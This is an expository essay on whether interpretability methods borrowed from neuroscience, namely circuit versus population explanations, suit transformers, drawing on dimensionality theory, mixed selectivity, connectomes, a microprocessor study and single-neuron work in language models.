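# How transformers differ from brains, and what this means for interpretability methods borrowed from neuroscience

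## Circuit and population explanations, and how a transformer computes

Interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. This is an open question even for the developers of a large language model, because nobody wrote the procedure. Training adjusted billions of numerical weights until the model predicted text well, and researchers have to work out what those weights compute. Neuroscientists have had the same kind of problem with brains for over a century, so interpretability researchers have borrowed experimental methods from them, along with opinions about what makes a good explanation.

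Some neuroscientists explain cognition by tracing signals through identified neurons and the connections between them. Others describe the joint activity of whole populations of neurons and treat the wiring as secondary. Some interpretability researchers argue that the population approach has explained the brain better and should therefore explain language models better too. Whether they are right depends a lot on how similar brains are to transformers, the type of network used in nearly all language models.

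### Two views of cognition

In 2021 the philosopher David Barack and the neuroscientist John Krakauer set out the two approaches as rival views of cognition, which they define as computation over representations that produces behaviour. Most neuroscientists call any signal that carries information and guides behaviour a "representation". Barack and Krakauer use the word more strictly. In their sense, a representation must be about something and must be able to occur when that thing is absent. A pattern in visual cortex that appears whenever a monkey sees an aeroplane is therefore not enough, and the same pattern in someone who is only planning a flight would be better evidence.

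The Sherringtonian view is named after Charles Sherrington, the physiologist who explained reflexes by the connections among particular neurons. Its defenders expect to explain thought in the same way. Each neuron transforms the signals it receives and passes the result along specific connections, so explaining a decision means saying which neurons do what to which inputs. A circuit explanation, in this sense, mainly describes identified units, the connections between them and what each unit does to its input.

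The Hopfieldian view is named after John Hopfield, who showed in the 1980s how a network could compute through the collective activity of its neurons. It describes activity in a neural space, where each axis is the firing rate of one neuron. The activity of the whole population at one moment is a single point in this space. The points that a brain actually visits usually lie on a much smaller curved surface within the space, called a manifold. *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex* illustrates this with primary visual cortex, where neurons respond to the orientation of a stimulus. Because orientation is circular, the population's responses form a ring.

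On this view, a computation is a movement of the point through the space, or a transformation of one space into another. Representations are basins of attraction, regions in which nearby states all flow towards the same place. A population explanation is therefore given mainly in terms of the states of many units taken together, the space those states form, and movement within that space. Although the view is named after Hopfield, it does not require the brain to be a Hopfield network, which is one specific mathematical model.

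Proponents of circuit and population explanations agree that neurons are connected and form populations. They disagree about the *first-level explainer*, the thing that an explanation of the phenomenon should mention first. Barack and Krakauer give the example of a window that broke because a fast, hard ball hit brittle glass. The molecular structure of the glass explains why it was brittle, so it belongs one level below the explanation of the breakage. A circuit explanation puts neurons and their connections at the first level, while a population explanation puts properties of the neural space there and uses neurons only to explain the space.

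### One decision, explained twice

In the standard example, a monkey watches a field of moving dots. Some of the dots drift together left or right while the rest move at random, and the monkey reports the overall direction with an eye movement. Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024), in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, found that a bounded drift-diffusion model fits both the choices and the reaction times well. In such a model, noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches a bound that ends the decision. The experimenters also added a 100-millisecond pulse of weak motion on half of the trials, and its effect on choices and reaction times also suggested accumulation.

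In the circuit explanation, a kind of neuron with known inputs and outputs carries out each step. Neurons in area MT of visual cortex fire according to the direction and speed of the motion. They project to the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), where a neuron takes the difference between the "rightward" and "leftward" MT signals and sums it over time. One group of LIP neurons does this for a rightward choice and another for a leftward choice, and the first group to reach a threshold triggers the eye movement.

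The population explanation treats the same MT neuron as one member of a population whose joint state, a point in neural space, represents the speed and direction of the motion. The evidence for preferring this description comes from neurons that don't fit the circuit explanation. Many LIP neurons show no accumulation individually, but it appears when experimenters combine their activity. In prefrontal cortex, on a similar task, accumulation appears in a projection of the population's activity onto two axes, one for the choice and one for the strength of the motion. The decision is then a trajectory across that plane. *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks* similarly notes that hand-built circuit models don't capture the variety of single-neuron responses in cortex. It adds that people build these models because they link wiring to dynamics and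 behaviour, and so predict what will happen when an experimenter disturbs the wiring.

Recording more neurons does not by itself settle whether a circuit or a population explanation is right. Talluri and Nienborg (2024) compare the brain to a flock of birds in *Tracking the evolution of a single choice*, their commentary on the Steinemann experiment. Watching one bird turn, however often, may not reveal how the flock turns. Recording hundreds of neurons at once provided further evidence for drift-diffusion dynamics. But Steinemann and colleagues also identified a subset of LIP neurons by what those neurons respond to, which is information a defender of circuits would want.

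The number of neurons involved, then, does not distinguish circuit explanations from population explanations. A defender of circuit explanations can accept population codes, provided that each neuron has its role in the code because of its own properties and connections. The ring in visual cortex fits this view, since the responses of single neurons to different orientations jointly determine the ring's shape. A defender of population explanations can likewise accept that a few cells sometimes drive most of the activity. Population phenomena count against the circuit view only if attempts to explain them by local circuits fail. One way to tell the two kinds of explanation apart is to sample different neurons from the same population. The trajectory through neural space should look much the same, whereas an account of the wiring would have to change.

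A single neuron can compute "exclusive or" (A or B, but not both). Suppose neuron C receives A with weight −1 and B with weight +1, where each input is 0 or 1, and fires whenever the absolute value of the sum exceeds 0.5. C then fires when exactly one input is active and stays silent otherwise. This undermines a popular argument against circuit explanations, which holds that cognition needs populations because single neurons cannot compute "exclusive or". Barack and Krakauer reject that argument, although they favour the population view. A weaker objection remains, which is that every such categorisation would need its own dedicated neurons.

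Their best experimental case comes from a memory task in which monkeys saw two pictures in sequence and had to recognise or recall them after a delay. When the monkeys made errors, population activity in lateral prefrontal cortex varied along fewer independent dimensions than when they answered correctly. The difference disappeared when the analysis left out the neurons' nonlinear responses to combinations of conditions. The number of dimensions is a property of the population, and here it helps to explain the monkeys' errors.

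Barack and Krakauer also argue that population explanations apply more broadly, since any system that can be described as nodes and connections can be described as moving through a state space, but not the other way round. I think this argument carries little weight, because we learn little about a particular system from a description that fits every system. Grid cells, single neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves about, are one known difficulty for their view. Barack and Krakauer reply that these cells are a by-product of how the population tracks position. They also leave open the possibility that circuit explanations suit older structures such as the spinal cord, while population explanations suit more flexible regions.

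### The argument from neuroscience

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, carried the distinction over to language models. Representation engineering is their name for reading and changing high-level concepts, such as honesty, in a network's activations, typically through a direction that separates contrasting inputs. They used the history of neuroscience to motivate it, roughly as follows:

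1. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer networks, explains them in terms of neurons and circuits. That puts it on the Sherringtonian side.
2. In neuroscience the Sherringtonian view succeeded with simple mechanisms but struggled with more complex phenomena.
3. The Hopfieldian view has shown more promise in scaling to higher-level cognition.
4. Machine learning had no counterpart to the Hopfieldian view, so an approach built around representations could improve researchers' understanding and control of AI systems.

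The inference needs one more premise, which Zou and colleagues do not state: whatever made population explanations more useful for brains also holds for artificial networks. If neuroscientists turned to populations because of something transformers lack, the track record in premises 2 and 3 gives no reason to expect population explanations to be more useful for transformers too.

The first premise also needs qualifying, because some circuits already contain something like a population. Zou and colleagues at one point describe circuits as connections between "individual neurons or features", and in this field a feature is often a direction across many units (a unit is one coordinate of an activation vector). The label "Sherringtonian" fits best where researchers name particular neurons or attention heads.

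They concluded only that the representational view could help, and they called for both bottom-up and top-down research. Later versions of the argument vary in strength. Zou (2024), in *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability*, still said that combining the approaches could be interesting, but added that neuroscientists are gradually moving towards the Hopfieldian view. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought from the Hopfieldian View*, call that view "generally considered more advanced" and cite Barack and Krakauer. This overstates the source, because Barack and Krakauer argue for the population view but also report that many researchers still hold the other one.

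Two further arguments usually accompany the one from neuroscience. The first is about complex systems in general. Zou's example is the ideal gas law, which predicts a gas's behaviour from its volume, temperature and pressure without tracking individual particles. The second is that networks often keep working after researchers remove entire layers, which Zou and colleagues consider incompatible with a purely circuit-based account. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) relies on both arguments and compares this robustness to the brain's. But the layer-removal experiments are direct evidence about artificial networks, so their strength as evidence does not depend on neuroscience.

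Interpretability research on transformers has adopted only part of the Hopfieldian view. In their survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) centre the analysis on activation across a global population of neurons. They base the field's methods on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode high-level concepts as directions or flat subspaces. This approach keeps the Hopfieldian idea of a representational space but drops most of the dynamics. Hu and colleagues explicitly leave attractors to future work, although Barack and Krakauer define representations as basins of attraction.

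### How a transformer computes

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding step then looks up a vector for each token, a list of numbers whose length ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) begins with a transformer that has no layers. It converts the current token's vector directly into a score for every possible next token, so it can learn only which tokens tend to follow which. Everything else a transformer does comes from the layers between the embedding and the scores. GPT-3 (2020) has 96 of them, and each contains an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron).

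An attention layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, and their job is to move information between tokens. Write $x_j$ for the vector of token $j$. The output of a head at token $i$ is

$$W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j .$$

The matrix $W_V$ extracts some information from each token's vector, the weights $A_{ij}$ set how much of it token $i$ receives from each token $j$, and $W_O$ converts the result into a vector that the head adds to token $i$'s vector. The head computes the weights $A_{ij}$ afresh for each text by comparing the tokens' vectors. In models that generate text, token $i$ receives information only from itself and the tokens before it.

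The MLP works on each token separately. Each of its hidden units takes a weighted sum of the coordinates of the token's vector, applies a nonlinear function to that sum, and contributes to the output in proportion to the result. These hidden units are usually called the transformer's "neurons", and an MLP typically has four times as many of them as there are coordinates in the token's vector.

Neither the heads nor the MLP replace the vector. They add to it. The running vector for a token is its residual stream, and if $h(l)$ is the stream before layer $l$, then

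$$h(l+1) = h(l) + f_l(h(l)),$$

where $f_l$ stands for everything that layer $l$ computes. (For the attention heads, $f_l$ also depends on the streams of earlier tokens, which the notation leaves out.) Applying the rule over and over shows that the stream at any depth is the original embedding plus the sum of all outputs so far. Whatever one layer adds stays available to every later layer unless some component cancels it, and this complicates the question of what counts as a connection in a circuit. Note also the subscript on $f_l$: each layer has its own weights, so the stream does not go through the same update twice.

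After the last layer, an unembedding step turns the final token's stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and another function converts these scores into probabilities. That completes one forward pass. To write a longer text, the system picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the input and runs another forward pass.

Elhage and colleagues gave a circuit explanation of how small models without MLPs use patterns in their prompts. They found "induction heads", which attend to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability that it comes next. These heads form only in models with at least two attention layers, because one head has to prepare information for another. A population explanation would instead describe which regions or directions in the space of the vector $h(l)$ correspond to which contents, and how the vector moves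 from layer to layer.

### Differences from brains

*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), a short essay by a researcher who studies artificial neural networks, lists ways in which these networks are easier to study than brains. Several of the differences below appear in that essay, and the rest concern how transformers compute and how they are created.

- Complete access: researchers can record every unit in a model, without noise, for as many inputs as they like, and they can read off every weight. Neuroscientists record a sample of neurons, and even a full wiring diagram would not give them the strengths of the connections.
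- One pass per token: within a forward pass, signals go through the layers once and in one direction. Brains have loops at many scales.
- No settling: a standard transformer does not repeat one update until its state stops changing, as a network with attractors does.
- A shared residual stream: heads and MLPs communicate by adding to a common vector, where neurons have particular synapses onto particular cells.
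- Exact interventions: an experimenter can set any activation to any value and rerun the same input on an identical copy of the model.
- Self-repair without plasticity: when researchers remove a component, later ones sometimes make up part of the loss in the same forward pass, with no change in any weight. An injured brain can also change its connections.
- Known training: developers choose the objective, the architecture and the learning rule of a model, and they have a record of all three. Nobody has an equivalent record for a brain.

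## Did recording limits or the brain itself lead neuroscience to population explanations?

Neuroscientists came to favour population explanations in the same decades that they learned to record many neurons at once. There are two plausible reasons for the change. The sampling hypothesis is that they could record only a small, noisy sample of a brain's activity, which could support no more than a summary of the population. The brain-structure hypothesis is that brains spread information over so many neurons that studying single cells explains little, however good the data.

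If neuroscientists adopted population explanations because they could record only a sample of neurons, that reason doesn't apply to language models, which researchers can access completely. If they adopted population explanations because of the brain's structure, the reason also applies to any network that spreads information in a similar way.

If neuroscientists turned to population explanations because they could record only a sample of neurons, those explanations should become less appealing in animals where every neuron and connection can be seen, whereas they should persist if the cause was the brain's structure. But the animals with nearly complete data have tiny nervous systems, in which many neurons are recognisable from one individual to the next. If circuit explanations do well in a worm, the reason could be either the complete data or these features of its nervous system.

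The causes may also have worked together. The abstract for *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations*, a 2023 workshop at the computational neuroscience conference CCN, attributes the population view both to high-density recording and to the failure of single-cell activity to explain many cognitive phenomena.

### From one electrode to thousands of neurons

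For decades, most experimenters recorded one neuron or a handful at a time. Urai, Doiron and colleagues (2021) recount in *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* that experimenters usually picked cells that responded strongly to whatever they were studying, and that many influential theories treated the single neuron as the basic unit. So the tightest recording limits favoured single-neuron theories. If recording limits led neuroscience to population explanations, they must have done so later, when experimenters could record hundreds of neurons out of millions, which was enough to see a shared pattern but far too few to trace the wiring behind it.

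Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording* dates the earliest simultaneous recording to 1929, from a nerve in a frog's leg, and the start of multi-electrode work to around 1950. In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording surveyed 56 studies and found that the number of neurons recorded at once had doubled about every 7.4 years. They expected recordings of about 1,000 neurons within 15 years. Musacchio (2026), in *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*, judges that the forecast largely held, because recordings of hundreds to thousands of neurons are now routine thanks to optical imaging and Neuropixels, thin silicon probes with thousands of recording sites. Growth may even have sped up, since a later analysis by Stevenson, mentioned in xcorr's *Accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021), gave doubling times of 4.5 to 5.6 years.

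Stevenson and Kording also asked which models benefit from more neurons. A tuning-curve model predicts each neuron's spikes from outside variables, such as the direction of a movement, so recording its neighbours does not improve the predictions. For models that include interactions between neurons, accuracy grew roughly with the logarithm of the number recorded. Musacchio notes that this result came from very incomplete recordings. Once a recording includes most of a neuron's relevant inputs, accuracy should level off. Part of the advantage of interaction models may therefore come from recorded neurons serving as proxies for unrecorded ones, as the sampling hypothesis would suggest.

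Larger recordings also made the neurons in older single-neuron studies look less representative. Urai and colleagues describe a study of about 30,000 neurons in mice making visual judgements. Only about 18% of those in primary visual cortex responded to the striped patterns on the screen. In another study, researchers showed mice a wider range of stimuli and could map responses in up to 70% of neurons there. Experimenters who chose their cells by hand had mostly chosen responsive ones.

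### Why a few hundred neurons can be enough

A neuron's response varies from one trial to the next, so experimenters often repeat a task many times and average the firing rates. If the noise is independent across trials, averaging over $n$ trials reduces it by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. Averaging also lets researchers combine neurons recorded on different days into one dataset. But it removes whatever changed from trial to trial, and researchers can't measure how cells affect one another if the cells were recorded in separate sessions. They can still compute a population trajectory from the averaged data, but they lose most of the evidence for a circuit.

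The averaged trajectories are usually simple. Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017), in *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, reviewed 20 experiments in insects, rodents and monkeys and found that a few dimensions captured much of the variance in recordings of dozens or hundreds of neurons. This could reflect how brains work, but their theory shows that it can also result from the experiment.

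Suppose a monkey reaches for a target in time $T$. The population's activity changes smoothly, and $\tau$ is roughly how long it takes to become appreciably different. The trajectory can then turn into a new dimension only about $T/\tau$ times. If the monkey reaches in many directions, the same reasoning applies to the angle, which covers a range of $2\pi$ and has a correlation width $\Delta$. Gao and colleagues call the resulting limit the neural task complexity (NTC):

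$$\text{NTC} = \frac{2}{\pi}\cdot\frac{T}{\tau}\cdot\frac{2\pi}{\Delta} = \frac{4T}{\tau\Delta}.$$

They measured dimensionality by the participation ratio, $D = (\sum_i \mu_i)^2 / \sum_i \mu_i^2$, where $\mu_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal axis of the data. If the variance is equal along five axes and zero along the rest, $D$ is 5. They proved that $D$ cannot exceed either the NTC or the number of recorded neurons.

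Gao and colleagues then applied this to recordings from the motor and premotor cortex of two monkeys that reached in eight directions.

| | Monkey H | Monkey G |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded neurons | 109 | 42 |
| Time scale $\tau$ | 126 ms | 146 ms |
| Angular width $\Delta$ | 1.82 radians | 1.91 radians |
| NTC, for reaches of 600 ms | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Measured dimensionality | 7.1 | 4.6 |

In both animals the dimensionality was far below the number of neurons but fairly close to the limit set by the task. It barely changed when the researchers discarded half or two thirds of the neurons and looked at slices of the data. If the unrecorded neurons resemble the recorded ones, even a recording of all 500 million neurons in the motor cortex would give no more than about 10 dimensions for this task. Low dimensionality is evidence of a special constraint in the circuit only when it falls well below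 both the number of neurons and the task limit, so these results are not evidence of one.

Getting the number of dimensions right does not guarantee the right shape. To recover distances along the trajectory with a fractional error of at most $\varepsilon$, the theory requires roughly

$$M = \frac{K}{\varepsilon^2}\left(c_1 \log \text{NTC} + c_2 \log N + c_3\right)$$

recorded neurons, where $K$ is the number of task parameters, $N$ is the number of neurons in the region and the $c$'s are constants. The size of the region enters only through its logarithm, so a brain area a thousand times larger needs only a fixed number of extra recordings for each task parameter. For a monkey that reaches all over a sphere, Gao and colleagues estimated that about 300 neurons would keep the error within 20%.

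The formula assumes that the trajectory of brain activity is oriented more or less at random relative to the axes of single neurons. Suppose an experimenter records two of three neurons. The recording distorts the trajectory only slightly if all three neurons share in the activity, but badly if nearly all the change happens in the third. Barack and Krakauer's claim that trajectories do not depend on which neurons an experimenter samples therefore holds only when the activity is distributed across many neurons.

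In the monkey data, activity was distributed across neurons. Random subsets of neurons worked about as well as random mixtures of all of them, as the theory predicts for distributed activity. The comparison treated the 109 and 42 recorded neurons as the complete population, so it could not detect a rare but important type of cell that the electrodes had missed. Even so, the result connects the two hypotheses. Small samples made population summaries convenient, but those summaries could be accurate only because the activity was distributed.

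Dimensionality sometimes rises as recordings include more neurons. In *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity*, Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016) found that it rose linearly with the number of neurons in the sensory cortex of alert rats, and rose faster between trials than during stimuli. Gao and colleagues' task bound doesn't cover activity between trials, which has no task parameters. *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* extrapolates from multi-probe recordings to larger local populations and finds that dimensionality grows more slowly than the number of neurons, because the effects of correlations among many pairs of neurons accumulate. In that case, the brain's connections limit dimensionality regardless of the task.

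### Mixed selectivity

The brain-structure hypothesis is best supported by neurons that respond to combinations of things, because recording with more electrodes would not make these neurons' responses simpler. For example, a neuron in prefrontal cortex might fire for one picture during a recall task and for a different picture during a recognition task. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity. It is nonlinear when the response to a combination is not the sum of the responses to its parts.

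In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) analysed recordings from the memory task whose error trials Barack and Krakauer cite. After a second of fixation, the monkey saw two pictures in turn, each shown for half a second and followed by a one-second delay. In the recognition version, the monkey then saw a second sequence and reported whether it matched the first. In the recall version, it had to pick the two original pictures, in order, from a set of three. Four possible pictures gave 12 ordered pairs, and the two versions doubled this to 24 conditions.

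Rigotti and colleagues could still decode each aspect of the task from the population after removing single cells' selectivity for that aspect. They then estimated dimensionality by counting the ways of dividing the conditions into two groups that a linear readout could learn. A linear readout compares a weighted sum of firing rates with a threshold, and a division counted if the readout's accuracy reached roughly 75–80%. The number of dimensions is roughly the base-2 logarithm of this count, so 1,000 divisions correspond to about 10 dimensions. Dimensionality differed between correct and error trials, and the difference remained after the team removed the linear part of each neuron's response. The estimates extend to populations of 4,000 neurons, far more than the team had recorded, so those for the largest populations came from resampling.

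Exclusive or shows why nonlinear mixing helps. Let $x$ and $y$ each be 0 or 1, and suppose one neuron's firing rate is $x$ and another's is $y$. A linear readout fires when $w_1x + w_2y > b$. To compute exclusive or, it has to satisfy four conditions:

- It is silent when both inputs are 0, so $b \geq 0$.
- It fires when only $x$ is 1, so $w_1 > b$.
- It fires when only $y$ is 1, so $w_2 > b$.
- It is silent when both are 1, so $w_1 + w_2 \leq b$.

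The second and third conditions give $w_1 + w_2 > 2b$, and $2b$ is at least $b$ because $b$ is not negative. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no choice of weights works.

Adding a neuron with the response $z = xy$, which fires only when both inputs are 1, solves the problem. The sum $x + y - 2z$ is 1 when exactly one input is active and 0 otherwise, so a linear readout can separate the two cases with a threshold of 0.5. Without the new neuron, the four input combinations are the corners of a flat square. The new neuron lifts one corner out of the plane, which lets a linear readout label the corners in all 16 possible ways instead of only 14. A neuron that responded to $x + y$ would also be mixed, but it wouldn't help, because the readout can already form that sum.

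With mixed selectivity, the same three neurons serve every rule of this kind, so a new rule only requires changing the readout's weights. But the neurons become hard to interpret one by one. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) even say that a mixed-selectivity neuron doesn't mean anything by itself, because its response is ambiguous without the other neurons.

The benefit of mixed selectivity doesn't depend entirely on linear readouts. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* argues that mixed codes also make information more robust to noise. It tests this in the lateral intraparietal area, using a task where mixing would not help any linear readout needed for the behaviour. According to *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, the weights in the mixture vary from cell to cell, which leaves populations without clear functional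 categories of neurons. This makes a circuit explanation harder to give, because it has to name kinds of parts. A defender of circuits can still reply that each neuron's mixture is caused by its inputs, and that a complete wiring diagram would reveal the cause.

Neurons can encode information as a group without having any extra causal effect as a group. In *Critical scaling of cortical ensembles without cooperative amplification*, Ribeiro, Siddiqui and colleagues (2026) used light to stimulate between 1 and 16 neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice while imaging hundreds of neighbours. They found no group size at which firing together produced an extra boost, and the response grew less than proportionally with the number of spikes. Yet as the groups grew, it became easier to tell from the surrounding activity which group had been stimulated. These results support the view that populations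 represent information more than they support any claim that a population has effects beyond those of its members. However, sixteen neurons is a small group, and natural activity may recruit better-connected groups.

### Animals with nearly complete data

Researchers recorded about 150 neurons in an isolated leech nervous system while its motor pattern switched to either swimming or crawling. Urai and colleagues report that one direction in the population's activity space predicted the choice earlier than any single neuron did. The researchers then examined the cells that contributed most to that direction, which led them to an identified neuron that biased the decision towards crawling when stimulated.

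The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram in 1986. On Jim Rutt's podcast, in *EP 339 John Krakauer on Why Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer compares studying such a diagram to reading tea leaves. He considers it valuable to consult once an experiment has produced a precise hypothesis, but not an explanation. Later measurements of signal propagation confirmed that the diagram also leaves out much of what determines a neuron's effect on its neighbours. Whole-brain imaging revealed low-dimensional activity in worms during fictive locomotion, when the nervous system produces the pattern for movement without the movement itself. Population descriptions thus became popular for the worm decades after its wiring was available, which is the opposite of what the sampling hypothesis predicts. But one would also expect few dimensions when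 a behaviour is repetitive and neural activity is slow, for much the same reason as in the reaching monkeys.

Larval zebrafish are transparent, and their brains have roughly 100,000 neurons, so researchers can image most of the brain at single-cell resolution. The recordings give less detail about timing, because calcium imaging tracks a slow chemical consequence of spikes. Urai and colleagues suggest using such whole-brain recordings to test the effects of sampling directly, by discarding neurons from the data and checking what they would have added.

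The fruit fly offers the best case for circuit explanations. A wiring diagram, or connectome, of the whole adult brain appeared in 2024, covering about 140,000 neurons. In the same year, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a model of 64 cell types in the fly's visual motion pathways, with connections taken from a connectome. They did not know the properties of the individual neurons and synapses, so they trained those parameters until the model could detect motion. Its predicted activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. The model is a full circuit explanation, with named cell types, specific connections and predictions for individual cells. However, to build it the researchers had to assume that the circuit's function was to detect motion, in addition to using the wiring.

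The fly's sense of direction shows how the two kinds of explanation can be combined. In the centre of the fly's brain, a few dozen compass neurons form a ring, and at any moment one patch of the ring is active. The position of this bump of activity tracks the fly's heading. The population explanation is that the neurons act as a ring attractor. Their stable states form a circle, with one state for each heading, and activity that drifts off the circle returns to it.

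The wiring explains how the fly maintains and updates such a state. Compass neurons support activity near their own position, while inhibition suppresses it elsewhere, so only one bump remains. Other neurons receive both the current heading and a turning signal, and connect back to the ring one step to the side. When the fly turns, those on one side become more active and move the bump around the ring. Urai and colleagues describe a further step that the connectome made clear, in which a precise offset in the connections between two cell types converts directions relative to the fly's body into directions relative to the world.

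It is hard to say whether the population explanation or the wiring explanation comes first in the fly. Theorists had proposed ring attractors for rats' head-direction cells in the 1990s, so researchers knew what to look for in the fly. They then used the connectome to explain how activity moves around the ring, which they could not explain from the shape of the state space alone. A rat's head-direction cells do not lie in a physical ring, so the population explanation may apply to both animals even if their wiring differs.

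A recent result also complicates Barack and Krakauer's suggestion that circuit explanations may suit older structures such as the spinal cord. Musacchio describes a 2025 study by Komi and colleagues of walking and stopping, in which three dimensions captured more than 80% of the variance in spinal firing rates. Activity followed a ring during walking and settled at a fixed point when the animal stopped. The ring by itself is weak evidence about mechanism, since any population that repeats a pattern with every step traces a closed loop. But the study suggests that population descriptions are spreading even to the spinal cord, where circuit explanations began.

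The near-complete cases support a mix of the two hypotheses. Population explanations held up even when researchers had access to all the neurons, so sampling can't be the only reason for them. Circuit explanations became far more powerful once researchers had the wiring, so their earlier weakness in cortex was partly due to a lack of data. Population explanations therefore looked better in cortex partly because researchers could not see the connections. In a language model researchers can see them, so that part of the track record does not transfer to transformers. The rest transfers only if the model's units also carry mixed, distributed information.

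Another reason to prefer a coarser description applies even when no data are missing. Gao and Ganguli (2015) point out that a circuit model could be detailed enough to predict behaviour and still leave people without understanding, if they could get the prediction only by running the simulation. They borrow a standard from the physicist Richard Feynman, who held that people understand an equation when they can say something about its solutions without solving it. This applies fully to language models, because a transformer's weights let us simulate it perfectly. However, the argument favours compressed explanations, which could still be circuits with few parts.

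### A microprocessor as a test case

In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording asked what neuroscience's methods would reveal about a system people already understand. Their paper, *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with 3,510 transistors. The chip ran the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They knew the chip's complete wiring and could record the state of every transistor without noise.

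Jonas and Kording removed the chip's transistors one at a time and found some whose loss stopped one game but not the other two. Each of these does a small logical job that happens to matter for that game, so it would be misleading to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor". They also found transistors whose switching correlated with the brightness of the screen but had no direct role in controlling it. They then applied dimensionality reduction, a population method. Some of the resulting components matched the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory, but Jonas and Kording could recognise them because they already knew the chip.

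None of these analyses recovered the cycle that engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and executes it. Krakauer told Rutt that the paper caused a "huge uproar" among neuroscientists. The result matters for the sampling hypothesis because it shows that complete data do not automatically produce a good circuit explanation. It doesn't support population explanations either, since the population method also fell short with the same complete data.

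How far this applies to brains is debatable. Engineers designed the chip with separate modules, a central clock and little tolerance for damage, whereas neural activity is noisy and often distributed. Methods suited to brains may therefore fail on a chip. Dimensionality reduction, for example, is most useful when many units share a few signals, which most of a processor's transistors do not.

The choice of behaviour is also a problem. A game is a program stored outside the processor, so asking which transistors produce *Donkey Kong* is a poor way to learn what the processor does. A careful experimenter would compare the results of short programs that differ in one instruction. This is close to Krakauer's own advice to break a behaviour into its components before looking for their basis in the hardware. On that reading, Jonas and Kording tested a way of using the methods more than the methods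 themselves. The failure of several standard analyses also does not show that complete access is useless, because an engineer who knows what an adder or a register looks like can find one in the wiring.

Researchers have the same complete access to a transformer that Jonas and Kording had to the chip. They can also choose its inputs freely, which answers the objection about the games. But the chip has a simple diagram to find because people drew it before they built the chip, whereas nobody drew one for a language model's weights.

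## What complete access shows about single neurons in language models

If the sampling hypothesis were the whole explanation, researchers with complete access to a language model should have little need to study populations of neurons. This prediction seemed to fail at first, because by 2023 many interpretability researchers had given up on single neurons despite having that access, and were studying directions that run across many neurons instead. In 2026 several groups went back to single neurons and found them much easier to interpret than researchers had believed.

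### What complete access permits

In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, Chris Olah listed the advantages of studying artificial networks rather than brains. He was working on image networks, but most of his list also applies to transformers. Researchers can record every neuron's response to any input, and they can also create inputs. With an image network, they start from random noise and adjust the picture until a chosen neuron fires strongly. Whatever appears in the picture is there because it made the neuron fire more, which helps to distinguish a dog-head detector from an ear detector. Text can't be adjusted as smoothly as pixels, but in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave a language model short descriptions of neurons, and it wrote passages that activated those neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

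A model produces the same activations every time it runs on the same prompt, apart from tiny rounding differences, so researchers don't need to average over trials. One run on each of two prompts is enough to measure how the activations differ. The neurons also don't fatigue with repeated use, and they are unchanged a year later.

Researchers who know a model's weights can predict a neuron's behaviour before seeing it fire, which no recording allows. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) does this for GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Some attention heads in the model's first layer spread their attention in a stable way, so their output is approximately a weighted sum over the surrounding text. After calibrating on one sample text, researchers can use the weights to work out which neurons take that sum as input and what they respond to. One neuron distinguishes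 Commonwealth English from American English. The method doesn't need a large corpus, and it can find such neurons even if they don't fire on the sample text.

Researchers can check one another's work on a neural network because each can have an exact copy of it. Olah and his collaborators, for example, all know unit 4c:447 in the image network InceptionV1 as a car detector, and anyone who downloads the network can examine the same unit. Two neuroscientists can examine the same neuron only if they work on the same animal.

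Weight reuse, one of the advantages on Olah's list, helps less with language models. Image networks reuse their weights at every position in the picture, so the early layers of InceptionV1 have only about 1,000 different neurons, compared with some 150 million in human primary visual cortex. Researchers could study all 1,000 by hand. A transformer also reuses its weights at every token, but a large one still has more than a million different neurons.

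Only a few companies have complete access to the strongest models, because these models are closed and outsiders can only send them text and receive text back. The 2026 findings about neurons come from open-weight models. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether the techniques work on models with unpublished architectures.

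Access to the numbers is also different from understanding them. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) makes this point using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for explaining any information-processing system: the problem it solves, the procedure it follows, and the hardware that runs it. People fail to predict many of a language model's abilities even though they appear to know the model at all three levels. They chose the training objective, wrote the software as a series of matrix multiplications, and built the chips. Part of the reason is that the matrix multiplications are the same whatever the weights are, so someone who knows the software still knows little about how a particular model does addition or recalls a capital city.

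### Three features in two dimensions

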